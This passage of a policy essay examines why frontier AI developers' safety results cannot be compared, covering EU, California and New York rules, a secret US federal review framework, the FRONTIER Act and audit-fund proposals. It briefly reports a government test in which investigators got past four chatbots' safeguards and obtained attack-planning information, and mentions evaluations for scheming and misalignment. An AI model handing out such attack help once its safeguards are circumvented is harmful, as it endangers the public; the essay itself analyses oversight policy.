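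Fixed dimensions can also miss new dangers. A designer can add dimensions, but every addition makes the new edition less comparable with the last. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, which is a reasonable compromise. Artificial Analysis changes its index much more often. OpenAI's table used version 4.1.1 on 3 September, and Artificial Analysis referred to version 4.2 a day later. A profile therefore has to print the version next to every score. It should also have space for important findings that fit none of its dimensions, so that the current edition can include new risks.

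The most serious objection to such a profile is that a neat table with a grade at the top looks authoritative even when half the evidence is missing. The best reply is to show the gaps, as the Future of Life Institute did in a grid from its July 2025 edition. The grid listed seven developers' tests for four kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, and scheming or misalignment. Of its 28 cells, 14 were marked "None", and two more listed Meta as having given no quantitative results. The filled cells described different tests. Readers could see at once that the evidence was not enough to rank all seven companies.

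Showing the gaps in a grid helps only if people look at them, and a single grade is much easier to repeat. News reports on the 2026 Index led with the C+. This is a good reason to leave an overall grade out of a model's profile, even though some readers will find the profile less convenient and others will make up a grade of their own. Without one, someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised would have to start with the alignment rows. For Astra and Fable 5.1, only one of the three rows has a number for both models, and OpenAI produced both numbers.

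## Who can require comparable evidence

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to fill in the empty rows in that comparison. The European Union and several American states require developers to document their most advanced models and can fine those that don't. But their laws let each developer choose its own tests, so two companies can obey all of them and still publish results that nobody can compare.

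With enough authority, a legislature, a government testing centre, a licensed auditor or a body that the companies set up themselves could require every developer to take the same test, or at least to report its results in the same form. By December 2026, none had done so for the safety of advanced models.

### What the laws ask for

Governments agreed early on that developers should document their models, but not on how. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks in 2024, including the EU AI Act, a US executive order and the commitments companies made in Seoul. Documentation was a common feature, usually as technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets or incident reports. But most frameworks gave little detail about what these documents should contain. Partnership on AI recommended standard documents, partly because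 they would make models from different countries easier to compare.

The laws that followed are more specific, though not about tests:

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models with the strictest duties | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, by a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
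| What the developer writes | A safety framework, a safety report on each model, technical documentation and a summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Much the same as California |
| Who sees it | Mainly the EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions, and a new state office |
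| Prescribed safety tests | None | None | None |
| Prescribed format | For technical documentation and training data, but not for safety results | None | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that companies following the code comply with the Act. Other companies have to prove their compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

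Under that chapter, a developer must examine at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must set its own measurable limits in advance for how much risk it will accept, and it should release the model only if every risk falls within them. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying the decision. The public gets a summary only if the model might be riskier than comparable ones already on the European market, and only as far as the summary helps people assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office will therefore hold safety reports from several rival companies, but outsiders will see little of them.

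Europe already uses standard forms elsewhere. The Code includes one for describing a model's architecture, intended tasks and licence, and developers must publish a summary of their training data using an official template. Regulators could also design a form for the conditions of a safety test, since they have designed one for something as sensitive as training data.

California law gives the public much more information. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state can fine a developer for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the published claims somewhat more trustworthy than those in a press release.

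SB 53 also partly addresses the quiet revisions that Zhu found. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. But the justification doesn't have to list every change, so a company could explain the main one and leave readers to find the rest. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not cover its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the document most commentators read.

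### How two lawful reports can differ

Suppose two developers both have to report on hacking under SB 53. Developer P decides before testing that its model would be too dangerous if it solved 80% of a set of 40 hacking exercises. The model solves 60%. Developer Q decides before testing that its model would be too dangerous if it helped experts find even one working attack on a particular hardened system. The experts try for two weeks and find none.

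Both developers have published a framework, applied it and summarised the result, and both can truthfully say their models are below the threshold. But nobody can tell which model is better at hacking. Q's model might have solved 90% of P's exercises if tested on them, and P's model might have broken into Q's system within a day.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI and Anthropic published their September cards for Astra and Fable 5.1, but most of the safety results in those cards still can't be compared directly.

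Companies' own definitions can also be much narrower than the law's. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets both figures far higher. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California's law but not a severe one under OpenAI's definition, and the law doesn't prescribe a test for risks that fall between the two.

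A company may also have to study a danger for one regulator without having to tell anyone else about it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but as a signatory of the European Code it has to analyse harmful manipulation. It can send that analysis to the AI Office and leave it out of the system card. A reader who finds nothing about manipulation in the card can't tell whether OpenAI failed to test for it or reported the results elsewhere.

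### Must an outsider check the developer?

In its report on outside evaluators, NPR said that no law requires third-party evaluations and that the EU AI Act only recommends them. This was correct for the duties then in force but leaves out two important qualifications.

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires annual outside audits of developers, who have more than a year before that requirement starts in 2028.

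In Europe, a company that signs the Code agrees to have independent external evaluators test its riskiest models. It can skip this if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Signing is voluntary, so this is not a general legal requirement. But OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, so they must have these models tested externally unless one of the exceptions applies.

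The "similarly safe" exemption depends on a comparison that is hard to make. The developer has to show that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks and are alike in other respects, such as architecture. Usually only the maker of both models has that information, so the exemption will mostly help companies that update their own products. If both models score near the maximum on a benchmark, they could look alike even when one is considerably more dangerous, so regulators should ask for results on tests hard enough to show a difference.

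California has two new laws on evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies that developers could choose to use, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither early version would have required developers to hire anyone. Rules like these can make evaluators more trustworthy, but they don't help if a developer never invites one to evaluate its models.

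On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. Two companies could both keep the promise about evaluators but hire different kinds and ask them different questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their embedded evaluators.

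Audits may also produce less comparable evidence than expected. Many proposals call for a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer did what its own framework promised. This is easy to pass for a developer that promises very little, while a rival that promises a great deal has more ways to fail and could look worse despite a more honest effort. Stelling and colleagues found large differences between developers' frameworks, so two developers could both pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

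### The federal framework that nobody outside can read

The US government has its own process for testing models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order meant to give the government more visibility into unreleased models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. In early August, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing these models.

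It has not published the text. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian account, reports that a classified set of benchmarks determines when a model counts as a frontier model. Before release, government testers can examine models with safeguards reduced or removed. A related programme, GOLD EAGLE, started in July and uses industry partners to collect and pass on reports of software vulnerabilities. The government has not named those partners or published their terms.

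Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's own site, Allen (2026) argues that officials now decide which AI products reach the market and who may use them, although Congress has passed no law giving them that power.

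A government spokesperson answered that the government will not necessarily release unclassified material to everyone, TecnoAndroid reports. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents.

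The refusal came in a letter on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the index of documents that came with it:

| Withheld record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential deliberation or legal advice |
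| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Confidential deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The index partly supports Allen's argument. It shows that officials wrote to AI companies to identify partners cleared for early access, so the government has a role in who gets a new model first. It doesn't show that officials have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the framework is at least formally voluntary.

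TecnoAndroid also reports that only parts of the process are classified and the framework is not, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of national security. The document may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. The government has good reason to protect the benchmark questions and the list of partners, since both could help an attacker or a competitor. It would be much harder to justify hiding which dangers the tests cover, which version of a model the testers receive and what happens after a bad result.

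This secrecy matters because the government may have better evidence for comparing models than anyone else. If it runs the same benchmarks on unprotected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it can compare the results directly, which readers of system cards can't do. Google has acknowledged taking part with Gemini 4 Argon, but customers can't see how Argon performed or what it had to do.

The government's testers have also become less open. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries an Associated Press report, says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now renamed) has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor left after a few months. The centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this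 could lead officials to soften or suppress its findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more.

The Associated Press contrasts AI safety testing with how the government tests cars. Federal officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national safety standards. A buyer can compare two cars because the same agency crashed both in the same way.

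Even a government test may not produce comparable evidence. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help with an attack. But they gave two of the platforms a scenario about explosives and the other two one about the electrical grid, and they ran too few trials for statistical significance. The Office agreed with Anthropic that the results did not support comparing the platforms. The design was reasonable for finding out whether the safeguards could fail, but ranking the platforms would have required testing all four on both scenarios many times.

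### Proposals for a common tester or auditor

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a September CNN report summarised in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The CNN report described talks but no agreement.

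FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and punishes those that break the rules. It works because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A similar body created by AI companies alone would have neither compulsory membership nor government oversight. A developer that disliked its result could leave, and nobody could stop the remaining members from choosing easy tests.

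Elon Musk has suggested that the companies test one another's models instead, including those of three or four leading Chinese developers. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would give a competitor an unprotected model. A shared test that every company ran on every model would still be much better than OpenAI's launch table, for which one company chose the tests and ran many of them itself.

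#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and gives them more duties as they grow:

- Every such developer publishes a report when it deploys a new or substantially changed model.
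- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publishes a safety framework and hires an outsider each year to audit whether it complied.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, also hires a licensed independent verification organisation.

The annual auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, though the developer pays for the audit. A licensed verifier has a harder job, because it has to judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on everything a model can do and still reach different judgments because one expects greater benefits.

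Different verifiers might not use the same tests. An organisation that wants a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and a new official in the Commerce Department decides whether they are adequate. If OpenAI and Anthropic hired different verifiers, readers could get two approved judgements based on different evidence.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this approach, considers the variety an advantage. It argues that AI changes too fast for a law to prescribe one testing method, and that competing verifiers will improve theirs. Competition could also weaken testing, since a developer chooses its verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by taking away a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed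 to make. That is a good incentive, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anything exposed it.

The bill gives the Commerce official two powers that could make the evidence comparable. The official must set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, which could include a small set of common tests. The official may also set the format of the reports that developers and verifiers submit, which could require the same details about each test. Neither result is guaranteed, because the bill doesn't require the official to set a format and leaves the content of the minimum requirements largely to the official.

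A developer that breaks the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. Each order would have to state its reasons, and the developer could challenge it in court. These orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on these grounds, making the process far more open than the current framework.

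Fathom points out a gap between the fines and the emergency orders. It wants the government to be able to push a company to fix a known weakness before a catastrophe is imminent.

OpenAI has endorsed the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But LegiScan's September record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, wants Congress to legislate on AI safety quickly, MeriTalk reports. Congress will therefore probably keep considering the subject even if this bill fails.

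*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks third-party audits are not enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. One agency could give every model the same test, as with cars. But a testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head could not do this well, and a White House that disliked its findings could keep them secret.

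#### Assurance levels and a shared fund

Two other proposals address how deep an audit goes and who pays for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

A scale like this would help readers who see only the word "audited". METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and Apollo's planned four months inside OpenAI provide very different degrees of assurance, and printing a level next to each result would show the difference. The levels describe how rigorous an audit is, not how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could still undergo a very rigorous audit. They also don't determine who pays, what the auditor publishes or what happens after a bad result. Any of the other schemes could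 adopt the levels.

A July 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press proposed the shared fund, modeled on TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Under the plan, each leading AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund. A company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. According to the essay, large American companies pay their financial auditors fees in the same range.

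The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, and assessors would use approved methods and have to stop working with a company after a set period. The essay's cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. A fund would make it much safer for an evaluator to publish a harsh report, because the company couldn't cut off the evaluator's income. The company could still refuse access, so the plan needs a law or binding agreement that obliges members to let the assessors in.

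| | Who sets the tests | Who pays | What the public sees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body modelled on FINRA | The body itself | Members, through fees | Not settled. FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions | Fines or expulsion, if a law gives it that power |
| FRONTIER Act | Each licensed verifier, subject to a federal minimum | The developer | The developer's framework and reports, and a redacted compliance audit | Daily fines, and suspension of the model if the risk is imminent |
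| Shared fund | Assessors, using approved methods | Developers, through the fund | Not settled | Higher insurance premiums and legal liability, if insurers and lawmakers cooperate |

The shared fund and the FINRA model look better than the FRONTIER Act for making evidence comparable, because one organisation would oversee the testing of every company's models. The FRONTIER Act is much stronger on enforcement. The plans are compatible, since a law could require very large developers to pay into a fund that assigned them licensed verifiers. As of December 2026, the leading developers were still choosing their own evaluators.

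Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't by themselves change what companies do. She would add measurement standards, a way to tell other affected parties about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Of the plans above, only the FRONTIER Act includes much of this.

### What common rules could get wrong

The companies know the most about testing their models, so whoever writes common rules will depend on them for advice. The companies could use that influence to favour tests on which they already do well, or requirements that only a rich company can meet. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could restrict competition as effectively as a ban. It gives the hypothetical example of a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months.

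The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this, as the newsletter acknowledges, because a small start-up would not need a licensed verifier. Congress would also get a yearly report on the market for verifiers. But only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate advanced AI, and the bill's independence rules would exclude some of them. If the licences went mainly to large consulting firms that also sell services to AI companies, the system could repeat Andersen's mistake.

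Common rules could also make developers keep using a test after it has stopped working. A law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have forced companies in 2026 to report scores that the benchmark's former supporters considered contaminated. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from a record score of 13% to saturation in about a year, faster than most legislatures can amend a law. This is the best argument for Fathom's approach and a strong one against naming any particular benchmark in a statute.

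The same argument is much weaker against a common reporting format. Even when every current benchmark is obsolete, readers will still need to know the model version, the safeguards, the harness, the number of attempts and the margin of error. NIST already has drafts for much of this. New kinds of system may need new fields, such as one for how many agents worked together, but adding them doesn't make the old results useless.

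Even with a federal law, American and European rules would still differ. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to Europe's strictest duties but might be subject to none under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Developers would gain one set of American rules, but if Congress got those rules wrong, no state could try a better version. Illinois would also lose its audits, and the new Commerce official would decide what to require instead.

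American courts might limit all of these laws. SpaceXAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to a federal appeals court, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

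The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The lower court chose an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information, and California prefers a more lenient one. A broad ruling for the company could also undermine SB 53, SB 315, the RAISE Act and future disclosure laws. It would not affect the European rules or a contract between companies, so even people who would prefer a law have a reason to pursue a voluntary standards body.

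These are all reasons to design common rules carefully, but the current arrangement has the same faults. Developers already have the most influence over the tests, because they write them. They can keep using a weak test as long as it makes them look good, and their public documents already differ between jurisdictions. If a regulator adopted a poor test, it would at least apply to every developer, so outsiders could find the fault once and correct every result.

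The easiest first step is to require a set format for reporting the tests that developers already run. This would take them little work, since they must know their own settings, and it wouldn't stop anyone from inventing a better test. A regulator could then add a few common tests for the worst dangers, keep the questions private, and replace some of them each year. Developers would remain free to run and publish other tests. The EU's AI Office could start with the reports it already receives. New York's new office could ask for the same fields from January, though without a change in the law it might have to rely on persuasion.
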